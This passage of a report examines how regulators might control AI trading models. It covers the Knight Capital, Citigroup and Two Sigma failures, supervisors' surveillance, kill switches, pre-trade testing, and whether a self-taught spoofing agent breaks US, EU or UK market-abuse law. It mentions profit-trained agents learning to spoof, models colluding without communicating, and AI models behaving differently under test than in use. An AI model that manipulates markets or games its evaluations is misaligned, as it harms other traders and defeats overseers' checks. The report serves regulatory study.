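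The review depends heavily on the firm's honesty and skill, because the firm is assessing itself. The FCA found that some assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and compliance training. After its own review, the FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will meet the requirements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, FCA, 2025).

RTS 6 has detailed articles on releasing an algorithm but none specifically on retiring one. A retired program can still do harm if it stays on a live server, as happened at Knight Capital. Knight's failure and the other two described below each exposed a weakness that would be at least as dangerous with an opaque model, although none of them came from a strategy that nobody understood.

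### Knight Capital and the forgotten code

Knight, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an incomplete software update. According to the SEC, a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

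The update reused an old setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, so it now kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

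In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected such positions, but had not connected the limit to any control that could block an order.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team searched for the cause while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

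A control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have caught the error at once. It would work equally well on a neural network, because it does not depend on knowing why the program sends an order. In its briefing, ESMA now asks for a similar check when an algorithm splits a large order, to ensure that the pieces do not add up to more than the original.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that its system kept running while engineers searched for the cause. They could read every line of the code, whereas with an opaque model they might not find the cause in a week. The sensible procedure is to disconnect the model first and investigate afterwards. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect its system.

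### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and created an order for $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next:

| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| Trader's intention | $58 million |
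| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after two automatic blocks | $196 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | $1.4 billion |

A window showed the trader 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all together. Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped part of the basket. But the London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value, although its New York counterpart had used one since 2013. There was a limit of $2 billion for each share, but the basket held 349 shares, so the average order was only about $1.3 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). (The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment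 firms.)

The execution algorithm split the order into pieces to sell over the rest of the day, and further controls suspended 242 of the orders. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The people responsible for monitoring did not intervene. One team was covering for another and did not escalate 284 alerts. A second team's system had filtered out most of the alerts that team should have seen. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes.

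Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after 30% discounts for settling. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems only one at a time, so it had not seen what an erroneous order would do as it passed from one system to the next. ESMA's briefing draws on a review of pre-trade controls by European supervisors after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets.

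The execution algorithm did what its designers intended, and its slow schedule probably prevented far greater losses. Human approval, which firms often propose as a safeguard for AI, was the weak point. The trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about an order that anyone could have recognised as absurd. A person who approves orders from an opaque model has a harder job, because the orders may look odd even when they are right. After a few hundred odd orders have made money, that person could easily start approving them out of habit. A hard block on total value avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

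### Two Sigma and the altered models

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, bases its trades on forecasts from many computer models. In January 2025 the SEC found that the firm's employees had recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in how it protected some models could hurt clients. Many employees could change the stored settings of models already in use. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023.

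One researcher at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some funds earned over $400 million more, while others earned about $165 million less. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, agreed to civil penalties of $90 million, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules. The SEC based the case on an investment adviser's duties to its clients, not on the Market Access Rule, so a firm can be liable for poor control of a model even if every order it sends is within its trading limits.

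In September 2025 prosecutors charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley (2025), the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered the scheme, Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

The altered models kept producing plausible forecasts, which helps explain how the changes could go unnoticed for so long. The same could happen with a neural network, because nobody can spot a few changed weights by looking through millions of them. But a firm can detect such tampering without understanding the model, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights it approved with one of the weights in use. Changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. This simple check works only for a frozen model. If the weights change every night, the firm needs a secure record of every authorised update, or a deliberate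 alteration could pass for something the model had learned.

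## How can supervisors detect and stop harmful trading by such models?

Supervisors can halt a market within seconds of a crash, and with the right data they can catch manipulation that follows a familiar pattern. A learned strategy that does small, steady harm in an unfamiliar way is much harder to detect because nobody knows what to look for. Several academics and officials have proposed that supervisors test or inspect models before they trade, but most of these proposals have not been adopted.

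### What a supervisor can see

A supervisor normally sees a model's orders and trades, not the model itself. The main records each leave something out:

| Record | Contents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU transaction reports | Completed trades, with the algorithm responsible | No cancelled orders |
| EU venues' order records | Every order, change and cancellation | One venue at a time |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders, cancellations and trades in shares and options across the country | No futures |
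| Suspicious-transaction reports | Trading that a firm or venue suspects is abusive | Somebody has to suspect it first |

EU firms must report their trades by the end of the next working day. The number of reports rose from 7.7 billion in 2024 to about 9.2 billion in 2025, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). A spoofer's fake orders never trade, so they do not appear in these reports. To find them, a supervisor needs the order records, which trading venues must keep for five years. Some national authorities collect these records routinely, and others request them when they investigate.

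Both kinds of record identify the person or algorithm that decided on the trade and, separately, the one that executed it. The firm chooses an identifier for each algorithm and must use it consistently, so a supervisor can gather everything one program did on several venues. But the identifier doesn't show whether the program is a neural network or a ten-line rule. Two firms that buy the same model from one supplier will give it different identifiers, which hides a similarity that could lead to herding. The rules tie the identifier to a set of code or a trading strategy, so a network could arguably keep its old identifier after being retrained overnight.

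The reports also contain mistakes. When ESMA compared the two sides of the same trades, some of the recorded times differed by a few seconds and others by about an hour, which suggests that somebody had set a clock wrongly. Some firms had dropped the zeros at the start of a trade's identification code, so computers could not match the two reports. An error of one second matters little for a pension fund's trade. A fast program can place a fake order, trade and cancel in much less time than that, so the same error could put the events in the wrong order. (Order records are more precise, since the fastest venues and traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time.)

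The US built its Consolidated Audit Trail because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which authorities took nearly five months to explain. Exchanges and brokers now send it hundreds of billions of records on a busy day, and a code for each customer links orders placed through different brokers. The system costs roughly $200 million a year, and critics worry about keeping so much information in one place. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. The trail still omits futures, although the 2010 crash began with heavy selling of S&P 500 futures.

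### The gaps between markets

A venue checks the trading on its own platform, but it can't see what the same firm does elsewhere. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, call this the main limit of the present system. They add that venues have a conflict of interest, because strict policing may drive away traders who pay them fees.

Suppose a program places a large order to buy an index future on one venue. The price of a fund that tracks the index then rises on a second venue, and the program sells the fund there before cancelling its order. The first venue's records show a cancelled order, and the second's show an ordinary sale. Only someone with both sets of records, matched by firm and time, can see the connection. If the venues are in different countries, two authorities have to cooperate. Even within one country, shares and futures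 may have separate supervisors.

A case from India shows why supervisors may need to examine trading in a second market. In July 2025 the Indian supervisor, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of pushing up bank shares and their futures while holding much larger positions in options on the same index. SEBI alleged that on one day in January 2024 the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and gained about 7.3 billion on the options. Jane Street denied manipulation and described the trades as ordinary arbitrage. The alleged strategy has the same structure as the benchmark scheme that Shearer and Rauterberg simulated, though nobody has suggested that a learning program invented it. SEBI began its inquiry after press reports of a lawsuit between Jane Street and a rival, not because of an alert.

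Trading firms face the same problem in their own surveillance. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) reports that AI could help them follow abuse across instruments and venues. It would need data from all the relevant markets to do so.

### Waiting for someone to be suspicious

EU law requires trading venues, and firms that arrange or execute trades, to report suspicious orders and transactions without delay. National authorities received 5,981 of these reports in 2024, plus 782 less formal notifications, according to ESMA's *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025). Investment firms sent 76% of the total and venues 12%, although venues see every order in their own books.

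About 41% of the notifications, or roughly 2,800, concerned manipulation. That is one for every 2.8 million transactions reported that year, and there are far more orders than transactions. In the UK, the FCA received 3,806 reports in 2025, of which 679 (18%) concerned manipulation. The gap between the UK and EU shares may reflect differences in reporting habits more than in the amount of abuse. The EU's own share had been around 52% in each of the previous five years.

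These reports work best when the abuse has a victim or a witness. A broker may notice that a client always buys just before a takeover bid. But if a firm trades its own money with an opaque model, it has to suspect its own model, and it may see only a steady profit. A rival that loses money to the model sees the orders but not who sent them.

The reports also depend on firms' surveillance software. The FCA reviewed how nine investment banks test the models that look for staff trading ahead of clients' orders, and told firms to make sure they capture all relevant trades and orders, as Global Trading's *FCA* reports. If a data feed is missing, the software raises no alerts for that market, just as it would if there were no misconduct.

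### Known patterns and unknown ones

Most surveillance starts from a description of abuse. For spoofing, a rule might raise an alert when a trader sells shares and then, within five seconds, cancels buy orders at least ten times as large. An analyst can read the rule and explain why an alert appeared. Supervised learning can replace the rule with labelled examples, as in Byrd's spoofing detector. Both methods search for behaviour a person has already recognised as abuse.

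An unforeseen strategy may match none of these descriptions. The cautious traders simulated by Dou and colleagues did not send fake orders or cancel any orders. The harm came from how the size of their orders differed from what competition would have produced, and Dou and colleagues could calculate that difference only because they had designed the market. Traders who know the rules may also change their behaviour to avoid them.

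Supervisors can use unsupervised methods, which learn what normal trading looks like and flag whatever differs from it, without needing examples of abuse. But much unusual trading is innocent, such as a pension fund changing its whole portfolio in one afternoon. A harmful strategy can also look normal, particularly if many firms already use it, because the method then learns it as part of normal trading.

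Supervisors could also search for harm by measuring how prices moved around the trades made under each algorithm identifier. A program that pushes a price up and then sells will often sell just before the price falls back, but so will one that forecasts well. To distinguish them, supervisors could look at periods when the program was switched off. The program was probably predicting the rises and falls if they continued without it, and may have been causing them if they disappeared. Supervisors can make this comparison without understanding how the strategy works, but they need many trades, and periods when the program was off but market conditions were similar.

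### Ten thousand alerts for ninety cases

Even a good detector struggles when abuse is rare. Suppose a supervisor's program checks a million sequences of orders, of which 100 are abusive. It catches 90% of the abusive sequences and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones:

| | Abusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

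Fewer than one alert in 100 is right. If an analyst spends 15 minutes on each, the whole pile takes more than 2,500 hours.

The share of alerts that are right depends mainly on how often the detector flags innocent trading. For half of them to be right, it could flag only about one innocent sequence in 11,000. Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 100 abusive sequences, it would still raise 9,999 false alarms.

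Byrd's spoofing detector did slightly better than that, with 36 false alarms among roughly 505,000 innocent sequences. About 3.2% of the test sequences were spoofing, so nearly every alert was right. If only 100 in a million had been spoofing, the detector would have raised about 71 false alarms per million sequences, and only 58% of its alerts would have been right. That is still an excellent result, though the test was fairly easy. A developer's claim that "99% of alerts were correct" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common abuse was in the test.

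A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a different detector with the same error rates examined the 10,089 alerts, it would keep 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real cases. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably flag a market maker that cancels thousands of orders for good reasons.

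It can help more to count alerts by algorithm. Suppose the million sequences come from 1,000 algorithms, with 1,000 each, and one algorithm is responsible for all 100 abusive sequences. An innocent algorithm will typically have about ten alerts, give or take three. The abusive one will have about 99, and a supervisor can start there. But if 100 algorithms each commit one abuse, each will have about 11 alerts instead of ten, and none will stand out. Counting works for a model that has made a habit of manipulation, which is the most likely result of training on profit. (An innocent market maker with an unusual style could also end up at the top of the list, so the count shows whom to question first and proves nothing.)

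### Supervisors' own AI in 2026

ESMA worked with a group of national authorities, using money from the European Commission, to design and test AI models that detect specific patterns of market abuse. By spring 2026 it had finished the trial and was assessing the outcome before deciding whether to offer such tools to national authorities. ESMA's account of the trial gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the models would produce 100 alerts a day or 10,000. Models designed to detect specific patterns might also miss a strategy that nobody had described.

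A 2025 survey found more than 400 such projects among the EU's authorities, at every stage from idea to finished tool and covering all kinds of supervision. Authorities had shared the code of just over 20. Shared code should help smaller authorities most, since they cannot each employ a team of data scientists.

According to the FCA's *Composing the future*, the UK regulator held an event in 2024 at which firms explored whether machine learning could improve the detection of complex abuse. The FCA has also turned to OneMarketData, a software company, for a system that looks for insider dealing and manipulation and monitors for disruption in real time. Finextra reports that users can sort the system's alerts and design their own checks. People must still decide which alerts to pursue.

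Supervisors also use AI for work largely unrelated to order books. Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. A tool that reads traders' messages can help catch human conspirators, but not learning agents that collude without communicating.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in autumn 2026 that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Her concern is reasonable, because supervisors are still arranging to share data and code while some trading firms own tens of thousands of processors. But supervisors have the advantage of seeing many firms' orders at once and knowing who sent them, and they do not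 have to forecast prices better than the firms do.

### Circuit breakers

When trading is plainly going wrong, a venue can stop it without knowing why. EU venues must be able to pause or restrict trading after a large price movement, and each sets its own thresholds. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% stops trading for the rest of the day. Separate limits pause trading in single shares.

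A very short trading pause can be enough to stop a price collapse. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic check stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The share market had no matching pause, and some shares went on to trade for a cent or for $100,000 before prices returned to normal. A pause in one market may therefore not protect a connected one.

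These mechanisms suit opaque models well because they depend only on prices. For the same reason, they cannot stop manipulation that barely moves the price. The spoofing program in the previous section moves it by a cent or two and would never trigger a halt.

Trading halts can also do harm. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended it that evening. Investors who see a price approaching the limit have a reason to sell before they are locked in, which pushes the price towards the limit faster. The small gap between 5% and 7% probably made this worse. The design of a halt seems to matter a great deal, since the US halted its share market four times in March 2020 and a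 working group of exchanges and firms later found no significant rush to sell ahead of the halts.

A halt can also be dangerous for a careful trader. Suppose a market maker has bought €1 million of shares and sold futures of the same value, so a gain on one cancels a loss on the other. If the shares stop trading and the futures keep rising, the market maker may have to pay cash on the futures without being able to sell the shares. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses in individual American shares and funds made it hard to work out what many of the funds were worth, and traders quoted wider spreads or withdrew.

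### A kill switch for the whole market

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether autonomous agents call for stronger guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden suggested exploring this through simulations, including the joint project on language-model agents described earlier. The idea is not a rule, and the Bank of England has not published a design.

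Breeden also said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic". If each approval took ten seconds, an agent that sends 100,000 orders a day would need about 278 hours of human attention a day, or the work of 33 people. Most of the prices would have changed before they answered. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings at once, which suggests that human approval would be a weak safeguard even with enough staff.

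Some of the tools for stopping harmful trading already exist. EU venues must be able to cancel all of a member's unfilled orders after a supervisor suspends that member. This works if one firm's model is at fault and the supervisor knows which firm it is. A market-wide switch is for cases where many models react to one another and no single firm is responsible.

A kill switch could stop all trading, as a circuit breaker does, or only trading by AI. To stop only AI trading, the authorities would need to know which algorithms count as AI, and the algorithms' identifiers do not show this. Stopping only AI trading could also remove buyers from a falling market. If learning programs supplied most of the offers to buy, switching them off would leave human sellers with almost no one to sell to.

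Somebody also has to decide when the models are faulty. A falling price may be a correct response to terrible news, and then a halt only delays the fall. Automatic decisions would lead to false alarms here as well. In a market that trades for eight and a half hours a day, a detector that checked every minute and was wrong only once in 10,000 checks would still cause about 13 false halts a year. If people made the decision, they might need longer than the crash lasted. A temporary limit on the speed or size of orders would do less damage than a halt when the alarm was false, and Breeden's wording allows for such a limit.

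In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee wrote that the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank and the FCA agreed in April to take steps. The MPs' criticism covered AI across all of finance, so it does not support any particular kind of kill switch.

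### Testing models before they trade

At present, firms mostly test their own algorithms. Under one proposal, an authority or an independent laboratory would run each model in a simulated market and refuse approval if the model manipulated prices or made a crash worse. Azzutti and colleagues consider some form of mandatory testing inevitable.

A test works even on a model that nobody can understand, because it examines behaviour. It would probably have caught Byrd's agent, which spoofed whenever the simulated traders could be fooled. A public laboratory could also put several firms' models into the same market to see whether they herd or stop competing, which no firm can do by itself.

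The simulator is the weak point. Azzutti and colleagues acknowledge that both past and artificial data may fail to represent how real markets behave, and that firms know much more than the authority about which data matter. If the test stays the same for years, developers will tune their models to it, as researchers have done with the ten days of Finnish share data. Breeden also cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

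The workload is also a problem. If 500 firms each retrained 20 models every night for 250 nights a year, the laboratory would face 2.5 million approvals a year. Testing only major versions would bring back the problem of small updates that add up. Pre-approval therefore makes most sense for a small number of large, frozen models.

### Letting inspectors examine the model

Inspectors could also get access to models already in use. In 2015 the American futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed Regulation AT, which would have given its staff access to trading firms' source code. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a leak could destroy their business. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Azzutti and colleagues also warn that forced disclosure could damage innovation and competition.

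A neural network's behaviour lies in its weights, so inspectors would learn little from its code. They would learn more by running the model on the order book as it stood at the time of a suspicious trade and applying the counterfactual tests described earlier.

An authority can test a model that has traded only if the firm has kept the exact version it used, along with its inputs. The model itself needs little storage. A network with a million weights is about four megabytes, so saving a copy every trading day adds up to about one gigabyte a year. The inputs take far more space, and an agent that learns after every trade may need a more elaborate log. The authority would also need staff who could run the tests, and trading firms pay such people very well. The firm's secrets would be easier to protect than with Regulation AT, because inspectors could work on the firm's premises and take away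 only the results.

EU supervisors can already ask a firm for details of its strategies, limits and tests. A clear duty to keep each version of a strategy in working order would strengthen those powers considerably at fairly low cost. However, it would not prevent the first incident, and someone would still have to notice that something needed investigating.

### Licences

Regulators can license firms, people or models, and they already license the first two. Firms need authorisation to offer investment services, and since 2017 FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithmic share-trading strategy to pass a trader's examination and register. This requirement ensures that someone who knows the rules has worked on the algorithm, but that person may not be able to predict what a trained network will do.

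Licensing each model would go further, since trading without a licence would itself be an offence and the authority could withdraw the licence without first proving manipulation. But licensing would burden small firms more. If a licence cost €500,000 in tests and paperwork, a firm that earned €100 million from a model would lose 0.5% of that, while one that earned €1 million would lose half. Small firms might then rent a licensed model from a large supplier, which would leave the market with fewer, more similar models, as Hall and others fear. Managers might also treat the licence as proof of safety and watch the model less closely.

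### Regulating the whole life of a model

Azzutti and colleagues proposed in 2022 to combine several of these measures and match them to the risk. They argue that current rules treat all trading algorithms alike and focus on entry to the market and visible behaviour. They want rules that also cover a model's design, data, training, release, monitoring and later changes.

One proposal uses an existing scheme to grade a model's risk by its method, its capabilities and the harm it could do in its setting. Nasdaq's waiting-time model uses an opaque method but can only choose a number within a narrow range, so it would presumably rank low. A deep reinforcement-learning agent that chose its own positions on ten venues would rank high. Duties would rise with the grade. Tools with little or no risk would be exempt, while higher-risk tools would require tests, certification, human control and repeated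 validation. Supervisors could ban the most dangerous uses. An authority without the expertise to do this could hire specialists or hand the work to a new independent body.

The plan's main advantage is that it reserves the expensive measures for the few models that may need them. It also covers retraining, which a single approval does not. But the grades would be hard to assign, because a model that is harmless with €1 million can be dangerous with €10 billion, or once twenty competitors have bought it, and the firm may not know about the competitors. Firms would also have an incentive to describe a model as merely a forecaster, and the Dutch interviews showed how much such answers depend on wording.

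Grading software by its use of AI could also miss harmful programs that don't use it. Knight's forgotten code was simple and had no learning component, so such a scheme might have exempted it. Azzutti and colleagues partly avoid this problem by building on the existing rules for algorithmic trading, which would still apply to every program. They do not estimate the cost of the extra layer or define the exact boundaries between grades, and a supervisor would have to settle both before writing the rules.

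## Is it market abuse if no person intended it?

In Europe it usually is, because the main rule on market abuse (the legal category that covers market manipulation and insider dealing) depends on the signals that a firm's orders gave to other traders, regardless of what anyone at the firm intended. The American ban on spoofing applies only if a person intended to cancel the orders, so the same trading may not break it. Criminal offences in the EU and the UK generally require intent too, and competition law offers little against programs that collude without an agreement. None of the court cases described here involved an agent that had taught itself to manipulate prices, so any view of how the law would treat one is a prediction based on legal texts and cases about hand-written programs.

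### One agent, three firms

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade futures and rewards it only for profit. Like the agent in Byrd's simulation, it learns to place large buy orders, sell at the higher price that follows and then cancel the buy orders, though nobody told it to. In its first month of real trading, it places 10,000 large orders, and only ten of them trade.

How much the people at a firm knew about the spoofing may vary. At one firm, the developers noticed the pattern in tests, understood it, and released the agent anyway because it made money. At another, the tests found nothing, but the surveillance system raised an alert in the second week. A compliance officer closed the alert without looking at the orders, and the agent went on spoofing for two more weeks. A third firm tested its agent thoroughly with a good spoofing detector, found nothing, and received no alerts before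 its supervisor called.

The agent and its orders are the same in all three cases. The firms differ only in scienter, the guilty state of mind that many legal offences require.

### The American ban on spoofing

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, has banned three disruptive practices since Congress amended it in 2010. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), official guidance on the ban, reads a different state of mind into each:

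| Practice | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Buying above the lowest offer, or selling below the highest bid | None |
| Disregarding orderly trading in the closing period | At least recklessness |
| Spoofing: bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution | Intent; recklessness is not enough |

Industry groups asked the CFTC to also require an intent to manipulate, but it refused. To prove spoofing, the authorities need to show only that someone meant, when placing an order, to cancel it before it traded. One such order is enough. Cancelling in good faith, as part of a real attempt to trade, is not spoofing.

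The careful firm has almost certainly not broken this rule, because nobody there intended to cancel anything. It would be hard to attribute that intent to the agent instead, because the law applies to persons and a program is not one. A Q-learning agent also picks one action at a time, so when it places a large buy order, it has no stored plan to cancel it. One could see a kind of intent in the order's estimated value, which depends on what the agent usually does next, but a court would have to interpret "intent" very broadly to accept this.

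The firm that ignored the alert was careless or reckless, so it probably hasn't broken the rule either, unless it was wilfully blind. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A compliance officer might meet that test if they closed an alert after guessing what the orders would show, but not if they closed it because 300 more were in the queue.

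The firm that knew faces a serious risk of liability. It can argue that knowing a program will cancel its orders is not quite the same as intending to cancel them, since honest market makers also know that they will cancel nearly everything they post. But a market maker is content to trade if someone accepts the quote, while this firm understood that its large orders made money by moving the price and then being cancelled. A jury could reasonably infer intent from that.

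Under the rules in the table, recklessness is enough for liability in the closing period, when a venue works out the settlement price. Oddly, the firm that ignored the alert might therefore be liable for orders placed then but not for identical orders placed in the morning, although the CFTC adds that earlier conduct can count if it disrupts the close. Exchanges can go further in their own rules. *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019) reproduces Rule 575 of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which also bans, at any time of day, orders sent with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading.

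### Fraud, and what a firm must be reckless about

American authorities can also treat spoofing as fraud. The CFTC's Regulation 180.1 prohibits the intentional or reckless use of a manipulative device in futures and other commodity markets. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits similar conduct in securities, and federal appeals courts have held that recklessness is enough to violate that rule too. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that spoofing was not a scheme to defraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

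Under the definition the CFTC uses, a person is reckless if they depart so far from ordinary care that it is "very difficult to believe" they were unaware of what they were doing. The courts it cites differ on how to establish this. One asks whether the danger of misleading other traders was so obvious that the defendant must have known, while another requires examining the defendant's actual state of mind. If the alert read "large buy orders cancelled after sales, 400 times today", a firm that ignored it would probably be reckless under the first test. If the alert was only a reference number in a list of thousands, the firm might not be reckless under either test.

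It is harder to say what the firm must be reckless about. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* holds that every American provision used against spoofing requires proof that an individual intended to cancel the order. On this view, a large order that nobody meant to cancel is a genuine offer that anyone could have accepted, so it deceives no one and the firm had no deception to be reckless about.

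On the other view, the deception is the false picture of demand. An agent that withdraws 9,990 of its 10,000 large orders creates that picture whether or not anyone planned it, and a firm that ignores an obvious risk of this is reckless about deceiving others. This reading seems to fit Regulation 180.1 better, because the regulation expressly covers recklessness. If only intentional cancellation counted, the word "recklessness" would have almost no effect in spoofing cases. But the decided cases have mostly involved people who did intend to cancel, so a firm's lawyers could fairly argue that this intent is required.

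For securities, the SEC may not even need to prove recklessness. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that two of the three parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act do not require scienter. One of them prohibits a course of business that operates as a fraud on a buyer, and the SEC could argue that the agent's trading operated as a fraud on everyone who bought from it at an inflated price. A firm that had tested the agent badly might be liable under this provision, but the careful firm probably wouldn't be, because it was not negligent.

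### The European test

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, defines manipulation mainly by its effects. It covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, and any order that holds a price at an artificial level. It expressly includes cancellations and algorithmic strategies.

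This part of the article does not require intent. A different part, on spreading false information, applies only to people who knew or ought to have known that the information was false, which suggests that legislators left intent out deliberately here. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal similarly held, under an earlier British law, that the broker Winterflood could have committed market abuse without having the purpose of distorting the market. A firm also cannot defend itself by showing that each false signal lasted only a moment. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Dutch trading firm IMC, that a price can be artificial even if it lasts very briefly.

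All three firms have therefore probably broken Article 12. To use the defence, a firm must prove both that it had legitimate reasons and that its conduct fitted a market practice the supervisor has formally accepted, and no supervisor is likely to accept spoofing.

In 2016 the European Commission supplemented the regulation with a list of manipulative practices, and its entry on spoofing refers to orders placed with "no intention to be executed". The careful firm could still object that it never had such an intention. But the list only illustrates the definition in Article 12, so this argument would probably fail.

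The firm could also argue that its signals were true, because each large order was really in the book, anyone could have traded against it, and nobody intended to withdraw it. The best answer is that an order does not represent real demand if its owner will almost certainly cancel it as soon as another order has traded, whatever the people at the firm believe. A supervisor could show this pattern by replaying the agent in thousands of situations and counting how often it lets a large order trade. The rule can then be applied without proof of intent, but it requires a good description of how the program behaves. Borderline cases will be difficult. For example, a market maker that cancels its bids after a sale may simply have learned something from the sale.

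A breach doesn't always lead to a fine. The regulation requires national authorities to consider how responsible the offender was. Germany's securities trading law punishes manipulation as an administrative offence only if it was intentional or grossly careless. In Germany, the careful firm might therefore have to switch off its agent but not pay a fine.

### When it becomes a crime

An EU directive of 2014 requires most member states to treat market manipulation as a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. The maximum sentence must be at least four years in prison. Countries can choose whether to criminalise reckless manipulation too.

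The UK did not take part in that directive and has its own offence, in section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to create an impression of the market, or of an investment's price or value, that was in fact false or misleading. It must also prove either that the defendant intended to induce others to trade, or that the defendant knew the impression was misleading (or was reckless about it) while intending or expecting a gain for someone or a loss for someone else. Recklessness can therefore satisfy part of the second requirement, but the first requires intent, and a compliance officer who never looked at the orders did not intend to create any impression with them.

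The firm that knew is different. English juries may infer that people intended a result if it was virtually certain and they realised this, and its developers knew what the agent would do. (How a company can commit an offence that requires a state of mind is a matter for the next section.) The likely results under each rule are:

| Rule | Knew before release | Ignored an alert | Could not have known |
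|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing | Probably a breach | Probably no breach, unless wilfully blind | No breach |
| US rules based on fraud | Probably a breach | Disputed | No breach |
| Article 12, EU and UK | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Crime under the EU directive | Probably, if serious | Only where national law covers recklessness | No |
| Crime under section 90, UK | Probably | Probably not | No |

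### How a court found intent in a program

Courts have already had to look for intent behind orders that a computer sent. The leading case is that of Michael Coscia, the first trader American prosecutors charged with spoofing under the 2010 law. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal judgment, describes his method. Coscia placed a small order on one side of the market, then much larger ones on the other, at prices that moved step by step towards the small order. Once the small order had traded, his program cancelled the large ones and repeated the process with the sides reversed. A full cycle in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks of 2011, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him, and he received three years in prison.

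Coscia's lawyers argued that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders, so his intent was no different from theirs. Judge Ripple answered that an honest trader cancels because something happens after placing the order, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade at all. Coscia's program cancelled its large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), after any of them had partly traded, or when the small orders were complete. These were also events that happened after the orders were placed, but together they covered nearly everything that could happen, which means he intended to cancel the large orders from the start.

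Much of the evidence in the case would look different if the program had learned the strategy by itself:

| Evidence against Coscia | Would it exist for a learned strategy? |
|---|---|
| In Chicago, 35.61% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones | Yes |
| Only 0.57% of his large orders lasted more than a second, against 65% for other fast traders | Yes |
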